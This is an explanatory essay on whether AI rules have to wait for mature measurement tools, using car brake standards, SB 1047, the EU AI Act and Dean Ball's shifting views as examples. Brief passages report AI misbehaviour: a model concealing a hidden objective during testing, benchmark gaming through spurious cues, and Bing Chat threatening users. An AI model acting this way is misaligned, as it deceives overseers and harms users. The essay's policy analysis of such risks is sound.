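# Does AI regulation have to wait for technical tools?

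## What a rule needs before it can be applied

AI regulation means the laws and official rules that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The most extensive is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring and education or as safety components of regulated products. It also places separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. The United States and China have issued their own rules and policies.

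Most of these rules assume that something can be measured. If a law covers only the most capable models, officials need a way to identify them. If it demands accuracy, someone needs an accepted way to measure accuracy. A technical tool is a measurement, test, safeguard or standard that people rely on to apply or enforce a rule. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the research available at the time and found many of the necessary tools underdeveloped or missing. People who accept that finding still disagree about how lawmakers should respond. Much of the disagreement is about which tool a given rule needs, and for what.

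### Four uses of a tool

A rule can rely on a tool in four places. The first is the trigger, the condition in a law that decides which models, systems or companies a duty covers. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have the capabilities that create "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm, once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) to train it. This kind of trigger is called a compute threshold.

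Once a product falls under the rule, someone has to test whether it complies. If the rule requires a particular safeguard, such as a filter on a model's outputs, that safeguard has to exist and work. The rule also needs a standard, which is a technical document that spells out how to meet a requirement. An auditor checks a company or product against fixed criteria, which usually come from the standard, and without one can only offer an opinion.

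A law can be strong on one of these points and weak on another. The compute threshold clearly identifies which models the law covers, but it doesn't specify how to test them.

### A car brake and an AI model

In 2024, the American policy writer Dean Ball quoted a passage of US car brake rules in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He asked whether anyone could write technical standards of that kind for AI models, and answered no. The passage is not from the standard that now governs new cars, but the current standard would work at least as well for the comparison.

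The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* covers passenger cars built since September 2000, and other vehicles with a loaded weight rating of up to 3,500 kg built since September 2002. The trigger is a build date and a weight. The test begins with 200 stops from 80 km/h at a constant deceleration of 3.0 m/s², which wear the new brakes in. For the main cold test the driver brings the car to 100 km/h, with the brakes between 65 and 100 °C, and stops as short as possible six times, pressing the pedal with a force of 65 to 500 newtons. At speeds above 15 km/h no wheel may lock for longer than a tenth of a second. The car passes if at least one of the six stops ends within 70 metres. For vehicles too slow to reach the test speed, a formula gives the limit:

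S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

where S is the distance in metres and V the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h it yields 10 + 60 = 70 metres; at 80 km/h it yields 46.4.

Then the driver heats the brakes with 15 "snubs", in which the car slows to half its speed without stopping. The snubs start from 120 km/h (or 80 percent of top speed, if that is lower), 45 seconds apart, again with a deceleration of 3.0 m/s². The driver immediately follows them with two full stops from 100 km/h, one of which must end within 89 metres. The road must also have a peak friction coefficient of 1.02, which testers measure with a standard reference tyre by a method from ASTM, a private standards body.

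Rules this precise need upkeep. In 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had to amend several vehicle standards because the only manufacturer of the 14-inch reference tyre had stopped making it. The agency replaced it with a 16-inch tyre (NHTSA, 2022).

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and here it must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article doesn't specify which protocols or tools to use, how many trials to run, the test conditions or a pass mark.

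The two rules also differ in what they require. The brake standard requires a result, so a car that needs 75 metres to stop fails. Article 55 requires providers to test their models and to assess and mitigate the risks they find, so a provider fails by testing badly or by doing too little about those risks. Article 55 therefore doesn't need an equivalent of the 70-metre limit, but somebody still has to decide what counts as an adequate test.

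Car regulators also sometimes lack the tests they need. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that only software will ever drive, while keeping the required stopping distances. *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, quotes the agency's acknowledgement that the proposal does not address whether brakes are "actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario". According to NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, the agency is still developing standards for how such cars drive. NHTSA has decades of experience testing brakes, but it faces much the same gap as AI regulators when it has to test a program's judgement. In the meantime it relies on its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls.

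### Who writes the standard, and who checks

In the US, Congress left vehicle standards to the Secretary of Transportation, but the United States Code's *Standards* (2018) requires each one to be practicable, meet the need for safety and "be stated in objective terms". NHTSA drafts the standards and borrows methods from private bodies such as ASTM. Manufacturers, not NHTSA, then certify their vehicles. The published procedures govern the agency's own compliance testing, as NHTSA (2020) explained, so manufacturers can know how the government will test their cars.

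In European product law, as the OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) describes it, the legislature sets deliberately abstract requirements and industry experts supply the detail in voluntary standards. For the AI Act, the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their joint committee draws experts from industry, academia and civil society, and Commission officials attend meetings but do not draft. If the Commission approves the finished text and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard and creates a presumption of conformity. Anyone who follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, unless an authority proves otherwise.

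High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before they are sold, and for some products this already involves an outside body. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), sets out what the standards must contain for this to work. Guidance and recommendations alone cannot confer the presumption of conformity; a standard has to state requirements that someone can verify. Yet the JRC accepts that no standard could fix an accuracy measure and threshold for every high-risk system, and expects rules on how providers choose and justify their own. A finished European standard would therefore be more like a procedure for setting a stopping distance than a fixed distance such as 70 metres. The Commission's standardisation request covers only high-risk systems, so it does not provide the "standardised protocols" that Article 55 refers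 to.

### Why companies need to know the test in advance

Top-tier fines under the AI Act reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm VdA. A company facing penalties that large will want to know beforehand what the regulator will accept.

The clearest legal treatment of this point is the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). NHTSA had ordered carmakers to protect passengers by means that required no action by the passengers, which in practice meant airbags, and would judge compliance by crashing cars with dummies inside. The carmakers sued. The court held that the agency could demand technology that did not yet exist, but it struck down the dummy specification because two dummies could both meet it and give different results. The specification allowed a neck anywhere between very stiff and very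 flexible, which changed the forces measured at the head, and it was also imprecise about the chest and skull.

The court said an "objective" test had to produce identical results under identical conditions, follow a rational procedure, and rely on instrument readings instead of human opinion. NHTSA had promised not to penalise a manufacturer when the dummies explained a discrepancy, but the court called this promise illusory because officials would decide what explained it. The majority reasoned that NHTSA could require manufacturers to invent a device, but not to invent its test at the same time. The court ordered NHTSA to delay the requirement until a reasonable time after it had issued a proper specification.

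Judge William Miller dissented on this part. He read "objective" to mean only "measurable" and thought the statute treated the safety standard and the method of checking it separately. He also thought the agency could make the industry help develop the test. He warned that the ruling would postpone a promising safety device indefinitely.

The holding depends on two words in an American vehicle statute and does not bind AI regulators, but its reasoning applies more widely. A company can work toward a standard it does not yet know how to meet, but it cannot plan for a test that may give a different result when the regulator runs it.

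### How legislators write around a missing tool

Lawmakers rarely leave such a gap unaddressed. One method is a feasibility clause, such as "as far as technically feasible", which ties a duty to what current technology allows. "Practicable" in the vehicle statute works partly this way, and so does "reflecting the state of the art" in Article 55. The duty grows stricter as methods improve, without an amendment to the law, but the provider and regulator may disagree about what the state of the art is.

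Delegation moves the problem to people with more time and expertise, so Congress never had to think about brake temperatures. Delegation also gives companies something to challenge in court, as happened with the dummy.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of systemic-risk models may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The Commission has endorsed a code for general-purpose models, but following a code does not give a provider the presumption of conformity.

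The legislature can also set a later start date. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start after two or three years, and the standards bodies were supposed to finish their work in that time. They ran late, and the EU has since postponed the duties. NHTSA similarly delayed its airbag deadline, moving it in steps from January 1972 to August 1975 by the time the court ruled.

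### Three kinds of missing tool

When an official explains that "the tools aren't ready", the phrase can describe three quite different situations.

Sometimes no tool exists. Reuel and colleagues cite a 2023 review whose authors found no evaluations for a wide range of AI risks. They also found no robust way to keep language models from revealing personal information under deliberate attack. A rule that depends on such a tool can't be applied until someone does the research to develop it.

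In other cases the tool exists, but nobody outside the company can verify its results. A developer can count the operations in its own training run, though according to Reuel and colleagues, outsiders have no way to confirm that a large run is even taking place. Some researchers propose chips that report or limit their own calculations, but better counting inside the company would not solve this problem. The remedy is access, inspection or penalties for false reports. Outside testers of cars without pedals have a milder version of the problem. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, they will need the manufacturer's private list of electronic signals just to apply the brakes.

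Sometimes several tools exist and no authority has chosen one. Fairness is the standard example. One can compare how often a hiring system selects men and women, or how often it errs about each, and a system may do well on one measure and badly on the other. Reuel and colleagues found no generally accepted way to decide which to apply. More experiments will not settle that, because the choice is about values. A more mundane example is how to command a "panic stop" in a car without pedals. Engineers can express the command as a target deceleration, a torque request or an actuator position. The industry has not agreed on one, and NHTSA proposes to accept whatever each manufacturer specifies.

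Real cases can mix these, and the parties may misdescribe them. The 1972 ruling reads as though an adequate dummy did not exist. Yet one laboratory had tentatively concluded that existing dummies could give repeatable results if they were specified more fully, and General Motors had already sent NHTSA suggested specifications. *The Process of Evalution and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*, by the NHTSA engineers Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly, records that the agency issued much more detailed specifications in 1973. The delay looks more like a decision the agency had put off than a wait for science.

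Lawmakers who face such gaps get three kinds of advice. Ball and others advise waiting for research and then standards before passing simple laws that require companies to follow the standards. Others would use the law to get the tools built, arguing that companies and researchers develop tests and safeguards sooner when a duty or a deadline creates demand. A third group thinks the problem is overstated because many useful duties do not need mature tools. For example, Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which they can do without a standardised protocol.

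## The view that rules should wait for the science

Dean Ball's comparison of brake rules with AI models is part of a longer argument about the order in which governments should act. In his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, he objected to two proposals. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted to make developers liable for any "cognizable harm" their models caused. California's SB 1047, then before the state legislature, would have punished developers after certain AI-enabled acts that did at least $500 million of damage. Ball thought both proposals were unlike the law for most products because they started from a bad outcome and worked back to the developer. Apple is not responsible, for example, if someone defames a neighbour with the help of an iPhone's autocorrect, which runs on a small AI model.

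Ball used cars as his example of liability done properly. No law makes it illegal to build a car that kills people. The state prosecutes reckless drivers, and the manufacturer will probably have to pay when the brakes of a well-maintained car fail. Ball argued that this arrangement is coherent because federal standards describe in great detail what a safe car does. He thought nobody could yet write a comparable description of a safe AI model, since researchers knew too little about how people use models, how models fail and how they work inside.

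Under Ball's alternative, researchers first study the models, with government help such as publicly funded computing power. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes standards but does not enforce them, then works with industry and academics to turn the findings into standards. Finally, legislators pass short laws requiring anyone selling a model in a given industry to follow the relevant NIST standard. President Biden had given NIST 270 days to produce a first set of standards. Ball doubted that this was enough, because he thought a proper standard of care would need breakthroughs in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and in alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals people intend. His argument did not cover narrow laws, such as Tennessee's ban on using AI to clone a singer's voice.

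The claim about carmakers is the weakest part of the argument. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held Buick liable for a defective wooden wheel, half a century before the first federal vehicle standards. Even today, a carmaker that meets every federal standard can lose a lawsuit, because the vehicle statute says that compliance does not remove liability under common law, the law that judges develop case by case. Standards make a carmaker's liability easier to predict, but they did not create it. Ball partly allowed for this, since he expected courts to do some of the work and complained mainly that they are slow and act only after someone has plausibly suffered harm.

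### What Ball has argued since

Ball has since moved a long way from that sequence. In 2024 he was still trying to stop early laws, and he helped draft a federal bill against state measures like SB 1047. His co-author called such measures "de-facto bans on open research and publishing" in From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*. After the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, Ball told the Lawfare podcast that one of its ideas, transparency about safety plans, was good.

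In April 2025 he proposed a way around the missing standards in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). The government would license several private bodies, and a developer could choose to let one of them check that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, nobody could sue the developer over harm that customers did by misusing its models. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a summary of the scheme, the private body would audit each developer once a year, and the developer would lose its protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Competing bodies could try out different technical standards, so the standards would develop through oversight instead of having to exist first.

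Three months later Ball put law at the start of the process. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) wrote that the chief task of regulation for the most advanced AI, at least for now, is arguably to reduce uncertainty about its risks. They wanted to regulate large companies instead of particular models. In September 2025 Ball explained to the interviewer Robert Wiblin why he had opposed SB 1047 but supported its successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The abilities of new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, had impressed him. He still held that "you can't govern the technology" until its shape and economics are clearer, but he made exceptions for transparency, whistleblower protection and well-defined threats to biological and computer security.

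By early 2026 he wanted more than disclosure. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* he still opposed mandatory safety standards, because he doubted that officials could design good ones, but he called for outside experts to verify that companies follow their published plans. In June he argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that people can learn what good safety practice is only through real-world experience. He proposed federal disclosure rules and government-certified auditors, and accepted that the government might require the largest companies to get the auditors' approval. He thought the auditors might know enough to write standards after some years.

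In Ball's 2024 account, research led to standards and standards led to law. Two years later, his account began with a disclosure law, which led to audits and perhaps then to standards. He still distrusts safety standards written by officials. He now works at OpenAI, and had already agreed to join when he wrote the June essay. He says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all support the broad idea of private verification, so the industry does not seem to consider his new policy position burdensome.

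### Why a crash test predicts later crashes

Ball expected standards to take years. Some computer scientists and lawyers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem think that standards of the usual kind are impossible without a major scientific advance. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked why a crash test tells a regulator anything about crashes that have not happened yet. Their answer is that a causal theory connects the two. In simplified form it is Newton's second law:

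F = m × a

where F is force, m mass and a acceleration. A car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h should withstand one at 30, because it decelerates less and the force is smaller. They give a similar account of drug trials. Doctors often set a dose by multiplying a patient's weight by a fixed amount per kilogram, on the theory that weight affects how the body absorbs the drug. Results from trial patients of a certain weight therefore say something about future patients of similar weight. In both fields the theory also tells the regulator which cases to test.

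They argue that deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, has no such theory. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts well, and the model may rely on any correlation that helps. Some models, for instance, tended to answer "yes" to any question containing "Do you see a", whatever came next.

Their main illustration is a talking toy for children. A regulator tests it with three dangerous requests and three harmless ones, and it refuses only the three dangerous ones. But the word "help" appears in all the dangerous requests and none of the harmless ones. A toy that has learned only to refuse requests containing "help" gets a perfect score, and may then respond to "provide instructions for building a bomb". A bigger benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) does not remove the problem, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes will tend to fit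 it to whatever accidental patterns the questions contain.

Car testing is somewhat less reliable than the comparison suggests. In the 1990s, US airbags that had passed the federal crash test killed more than a hundred people, many of them children, in low-speed crashes. The test had used a dummy the size of an average man. Stanovsky and colleagues could reply that this supports their view, since NHTSA found out why the airbags killed people and added tests with smaller dummies. They say that when a car or drug does harm, scientists correct the theory, but deep learning has no theory to correct.

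Drugs are a harder case for them. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without agreeing on how it works. They trust it because of randomised trials against a placebo, which don't require a known mechanism. Once a developer has finished a model, a regulator could similarly test it on fresh questions drawn at random from real conversations. This would give a fair estimate of how often the model fails in such conversations, though not in new uses or when someone is trying to make it misbehave. The claim that benchmarks reveal nothing about future behaviour therefore seems too strong, but the claim that a good score is little guide to performance on unfamiliar inputs is convincing.

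Stanovsky and colleagues propose two tiers of rules based on how people use a system, rather than concluding that governments should wait. If a malfunction would be too serious, as in medical devices or border control, a human must oversee and take responsibility for every AI suggestion, however well the model scores. If society can accept the risk, as with games or spam filters, the product carries a warning label, like cigarettes, and users decide for themselves. They acknowledge that a human overseer can become a "rubber stamp" and that researchers dispute whether warning labels work. Still, a legislature could adopt this regime now, because it depends on a list of uses rather than a test result.

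### The veto of SB 1047

In California, doubts about the science became mixed with other objections. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the final version of SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. They would also have had to be able to shut down models under their control (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

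In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener. In the letter, which the committee's Democrats published, she described AI safety science as "still in its infancy". She said developers had no standardised evaluations to confirm that a model might cause a critical harm. In her reading, the bill nevertheless based liability on NIST and industry guidance that nobody had written yet.

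The bill's supporters answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not require anyone to follow NIST guidance, and that NIST had already published some in July 2024. The first point, if correct, removes much of Lofgren's objection. The second is weaker because NIST's July document was a draft with recommendations for managing risk, and a developer could follow all of them without obtaining the test result that Lofgren thought the bill required.

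Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he asked for a solution informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which presumably means evidence about where their capabilities are heading. But he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". His other objections had little to do with immature science. He thought that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and that the bill wrongly ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting.

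Senator Scott Wiener replied through his office that Newsom was faulting SB 1047 both for going too far and for not going far enough. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. Broadband Breakfast, in *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, attributed the veto to tech industry objections.

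Later events suggest that the lack of a technical tool was not Newsom's main obstacle. He convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53, which California enacted that year, as a narrower bill written to implement the group's recommendations. SB 53 relied on transparency, so it did not need the evaluations that Lofgren had found missing.

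Newsom's request for empirical evidence also raises the question of what evidence could settle the risk of a disaster that has never happened. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor addressed this question in a 2024 essay on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Forecasters usually rely on similar past events or on a tested theory of how the event comes about. For human extinction by AI they have neither, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published probabilities as personal judgments expressed as numbers, and too unreliable to guide policy. This is a good objection to a costly rule justified only by such a number. It doesn't show that the risk is small, and it is a weak objection to measures that would be worth having across a wide range of estimates. Ball uses much the same test when he favours steps that governments are unlikely to regret.

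### The moratorium on state laws

In 2025 some advocates of waiting tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A week later the National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) restated the case for waiting. It warned that early rules may lock in today's technology, that interest groups will defend any law once it exists, and that many states lack the expertise to write and enforce complex technical laws. It also argued that even a definition of AI soon becomes too broad or out of date.

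Their best evidence is a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that innovation in medical implants suffered badly once the companies supplying the polymers faced a much higher risk of being sued. But this study fits their argument awkwardly. They want governments to rely on existing law, including product liability, before writing new rules for AI, and the suppliers feared ordinary liability claims.

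The campaign continued after the Senate vote. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and in June 2026 two members of Congress released a draft "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act". According to EY, the draft would override state laws on model development while requiring leading developers to undergo outside audits and report incidents. Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing either. Rubenstein argued in *The Myth of Inevitability* (November 2026) that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect people.

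None of these plans would end the ban on state laws when the science improves. The 2025 version would have expired after ten years, whatever researchers had learned, and the 2026 draft would replace state laws with federal ones. The dispute is largely about whether states or the federal government should make the rules. A moratorium could also block disclosure laws such as SB 53, which Ball now expects to provide the information for developing standards.

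### Impossible, wrong or too expensive

People who want to wait often make three complaints together: companies cannot comply with early rules, early rules will write the wrong practice into law, and small firms will bear the cost. These complaints need to be judged separately, because better science would help with some much more than others.

Companies were able to comply with SB 53, but outsiders couldn't agree on whether they had. OpenAI had already published its safety policy voluntarily for more than two years, so it could plainly meet the new duty. Yet within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, the Midas Project, an activist group, accused the company of breaking the law. Ball did not take sides, but observed that the policies are necessarily ambiguous and that no trusted institution exists to resolve the ambiguities.

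Events in Washington that June come closer to a rule that is impossible to follow. According to Ball, the administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears and had OpenAI's GPT 5.6 limited to a small set of US companies. He wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. The executive order behind the testing programme states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), but Ball considered the result a licensing system in practice. If he is right, companies faced a requirement that nobody had defined, and demanding a standard first is justified in that case.

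A regulator may also be unable to check compliance. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) raises this objection to formal verification regimes, which need clear definitions and stable institutions that do not exist yet. Koonin (2026) raises a related objection about the worldwide development of the most advanced models. He thinks a verification problem sets AI apart from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. These objections count against rules that depend on certainty about what a developer is doing, but much less against a duty to publish a plan.

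Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, give a historical example that supports the fear of locking in the wrong practice. California's 1975 flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard and spread potentially toxic flame retardants through American homes. The rule required the foam inside a sofa to resist a small flame for 12 seconds, so it had the kind of precise, repeatable test that Ball wanted AI law to wait for. But fires usually start in the cover fabric, and California did not replace the test until 2013. A mature measurement did not prevent the mistake, and may have made the rule look more scientific than it was.

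AI rules can become outdated much faster. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it, because it took too little computing to train. Ball also worries that a law written around a single finished model would make little sense for models that might one day keep learning after release. Waiting would avoid these mistakes, but as the sofa rule shows, a law also needs a way to be corrected later. Dickinson and Frazier suggest a sunset clause, under which a rule expires unless lawmakers renew it, and a compulsory review of whether the rule worked.

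Small firms are the easiest group to protect through the wording of a law. SB 53 requires a lighter transparency report from developers with less than $500 million in revenue, according to the California State Assembly, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that SB 1047's duties would not apply to startups with less powerful models. Such exemptions can weaken over time, because a fixed compute threshold covers smaller and smaller developers as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047's sponsors added the $100 million cost condition for this reason.

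Costs that don't shrink with the size of the firm are a more lasting problem. Ball estimates that audit fees average less than 0.1 percent of a public company's revenue, but that average doesn't show what share a startup would pay, and he warns that costly verification could keep new companies out. Better science would not necessarily help, because a thorough test may be expensive. How much small firms pay depends mostly on exemptions, fees and who has to do the testing.

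### How long to wait, and for what

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they can't foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Someone who advises waiting accepts that changes will be harder to make so that the effects can be understood first.

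Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) that authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected exploding boilers. But they compare waiting for clarity about AI to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up, and argue that not acting is also a decision that shapes society. They think the dilemma over when to regulate misleads people by suggesting that lawmakers have only one chance, because lawmakers can revise a rule as they learn. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for consensus safeguards now and stronger rules as experience accumulates. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit, though, that institutions tend to prefer stability and that rules often outlast the evidence for them.

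Dickinson and Frazier take that tendency as the main reason not to legislate early. They would rely on common law. Courts already use it to deal with defective designs, negligent operators and false statements, and lawsuits bring out facts that no legislature could have anticipated. This is a reasonable plan for familiar kinds of harm, but much less so for a rare disaster, because courts normally award damages only after the harm. Stanovsky and colleagues illustrate this with thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies before regulators demanded stricter trials. Dickinson and Frazier would allow narrow, temporary statutes for truly new, systemic risks.

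The restrictions of June 2026 illustrate the harm that waiting can do. Ball says that some officials and their allies had spent the previous year playing down the danger of advanced AI and treating modest state transparency laws as the bigger threat. When the administration became alarmed, it had no safety standard to apply and few people able to write one. Ball was a critic about to join one of the affected companies, but he describes a government that waited and then imposed something stricter and vaguer than the laws it had resisted.

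Few advocates of waiting say how mature the science must be. In 2024 Ball asked for significant breakthroughs in interpretability and alignment, without saying how to tell when they had happened. A year later he thought researchers would probably never solve such problems perfectly, so his original condition can't sensibly mean a complete solution.

Dickinson and Frazier come closest to an answer with what they call a sunrise clause. The legislature passes the law now, but its duties begin only when certain conditions are met, such as standard measurements, available independent testers, or an agency with enough expertise to judge the results. This at least gives both sides a list to check. Yet an agency's expertise depends on budgets and appointments as much as on science. According to Ball, officials fired the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI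 testing office, within days of hiring him in 2026, and the rest of its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed. If a law had been waiting for that office to be ready, the same officials could have postponed it indefinitely, and opponents of regulation have used calls for more evidence to delay rules before. A final start date would prevent that, but the duties might then begin before anyone could check compliance.

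## The view that rules should be used to produce the tools

A sunrise clause gives nobody a reason to build the tools on its list. Some researchers who agree that tools are missing want lawmakers to supply that reason through two kinds of rule. Evidence-seeking rules, which are much easier to defend, are meant mainly to produce information about a risk, for example by making developers report incidents. Technology-forcing rules require a result that no available technology can yet deliver, in the hope that someone will develop one that can.

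### Four gaps, two years on

Reuel and colleagues sorted the gaps they found in early 2024 into data, computing power, models and outputs. Some have since narrowed, though not always because of a new invention.

Their American example on data was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document the White House published in 2022. It says people should have "agency over how data about you is used". Someone who wants that agency first has to find out whether a developer trained a model on their data. Developers often don't disclose this, and outsiders can hardly tell without access to the model's internals. The EU's AI Act has since improved disclosure by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. But a summary won't tell a particular person whether their records were included or how those records affected the model.

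President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs that used very large amounts of computing power, but gave the government no way to check the reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on figures that developers report themselves. Some checking is possible when cloud companies cooperate. Software has used signs such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training on their machines with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the American reporting requirement before the tool was ready.

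For models, the missing tools were reliable evaluations of risk, and progress on them has been uneven. Outside groups such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit METR now test many leading models before release, with the developers' consent. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that tests of behaviour can show that a model has some ability, or put bounds on its bias, but can't show that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

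One example of a rule on outputs is China's 2021 regulation of recommendation algorithms, which requires online services to "actively transmit positive energy" and to stop the spread of negative information. China put it into force in 2022 even though, as Reuel and colleagues pointed out, developers can push a model towards chosen values but can't make it keep to them every time. Officials can presumably act without a reliable filter if they decide case by case what counts as negative, but companies then have to guess what officials will object to.

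Reuel and colleagues warned that badly designed rules could burden research and shield large companies from competition, and they did not conclude that governments should legislate first and let researchers catch up. They wanted researchers to work on the gaps and to help governments, which are short of experts. In the figures they cite, fewer than 1 percent of American AI PhD graduates took government jobs, while more than 65 percent joined companies.

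### A catalogue of what to build

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), written by more than thirty researchers, then turned the complaint into a list of problems to work on. It sorts them by what a regulator or outsider needs to be able to do (a "capacity") and what they need to do it to (a "target"). The targets are data, computing power, models and deployment. Four of the capacities (assessment, access, verification and security) apply to each target separately, which makes sixteen categories. Two more capacities apply across all four targets.

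| Capacity | What it allows | An open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Judging a system's abilities and effects | Measuring how thorough a test is |
| Access | Studying a system or its data | Letting outsiders examine a dataset without exposing private records |
| Verification | Checking a developer's claims | Confirming where a chip is |
| Security | Protecting a system from theft or tampering | Preventing model theft |
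| Operationalisation | Turning aims into requirements | Translating a policy goal into something testable |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following the field as a whole | Predicting future developments |

Technical work can help lawmakers before it is ready to be used for enforcement. For example, tracking progress in video generation can help them anticipate convincing deepfakes, and better information about how registration or disclosure would work can help them choose between the two.

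The catalogue supports mandates less than it may seem to. Many of the tools in it are speculative, and it does not claim that anyone can build them. Some also conflict with each other, since wide access to a system makes it harder to protect. Hardware that shows a government who is training a large model could also help it spy on people using chips legitimately. The recommendations concern research more than legal duties. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a summary that co-author Lisa Soder wrote for her think tank, interface, asks governments to fund the work through open calls and to do some of it themselves.

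### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the demand for evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue more directly for legislating early in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They were answering people who want strong evidence of harm before governments act, including Zoe Lofgren and Gavin Newsom in the dispute over SB 1047. They argue that industry used the remaining scientific doubt about tobacco and climate change to delay rules long after governments needed them. In 1965 a cancer doctor testifying on tobacco told Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". S. J. Green, who had run research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula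 for inaction and delay".

Similar wording doesn't prove similar motives, because people can ask for evidence honestly. The evidence also differed. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had reported that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas nobody has seen an AI disaster of the size SB 1047 was meant to prevent. The comparison is more convincing on the narrower point that companies held some of the best evidence. Fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change while their own reports anticipated severe harm. AI developers also know things that nobody else can find out. In February 2023 Microsoft's web assistant Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

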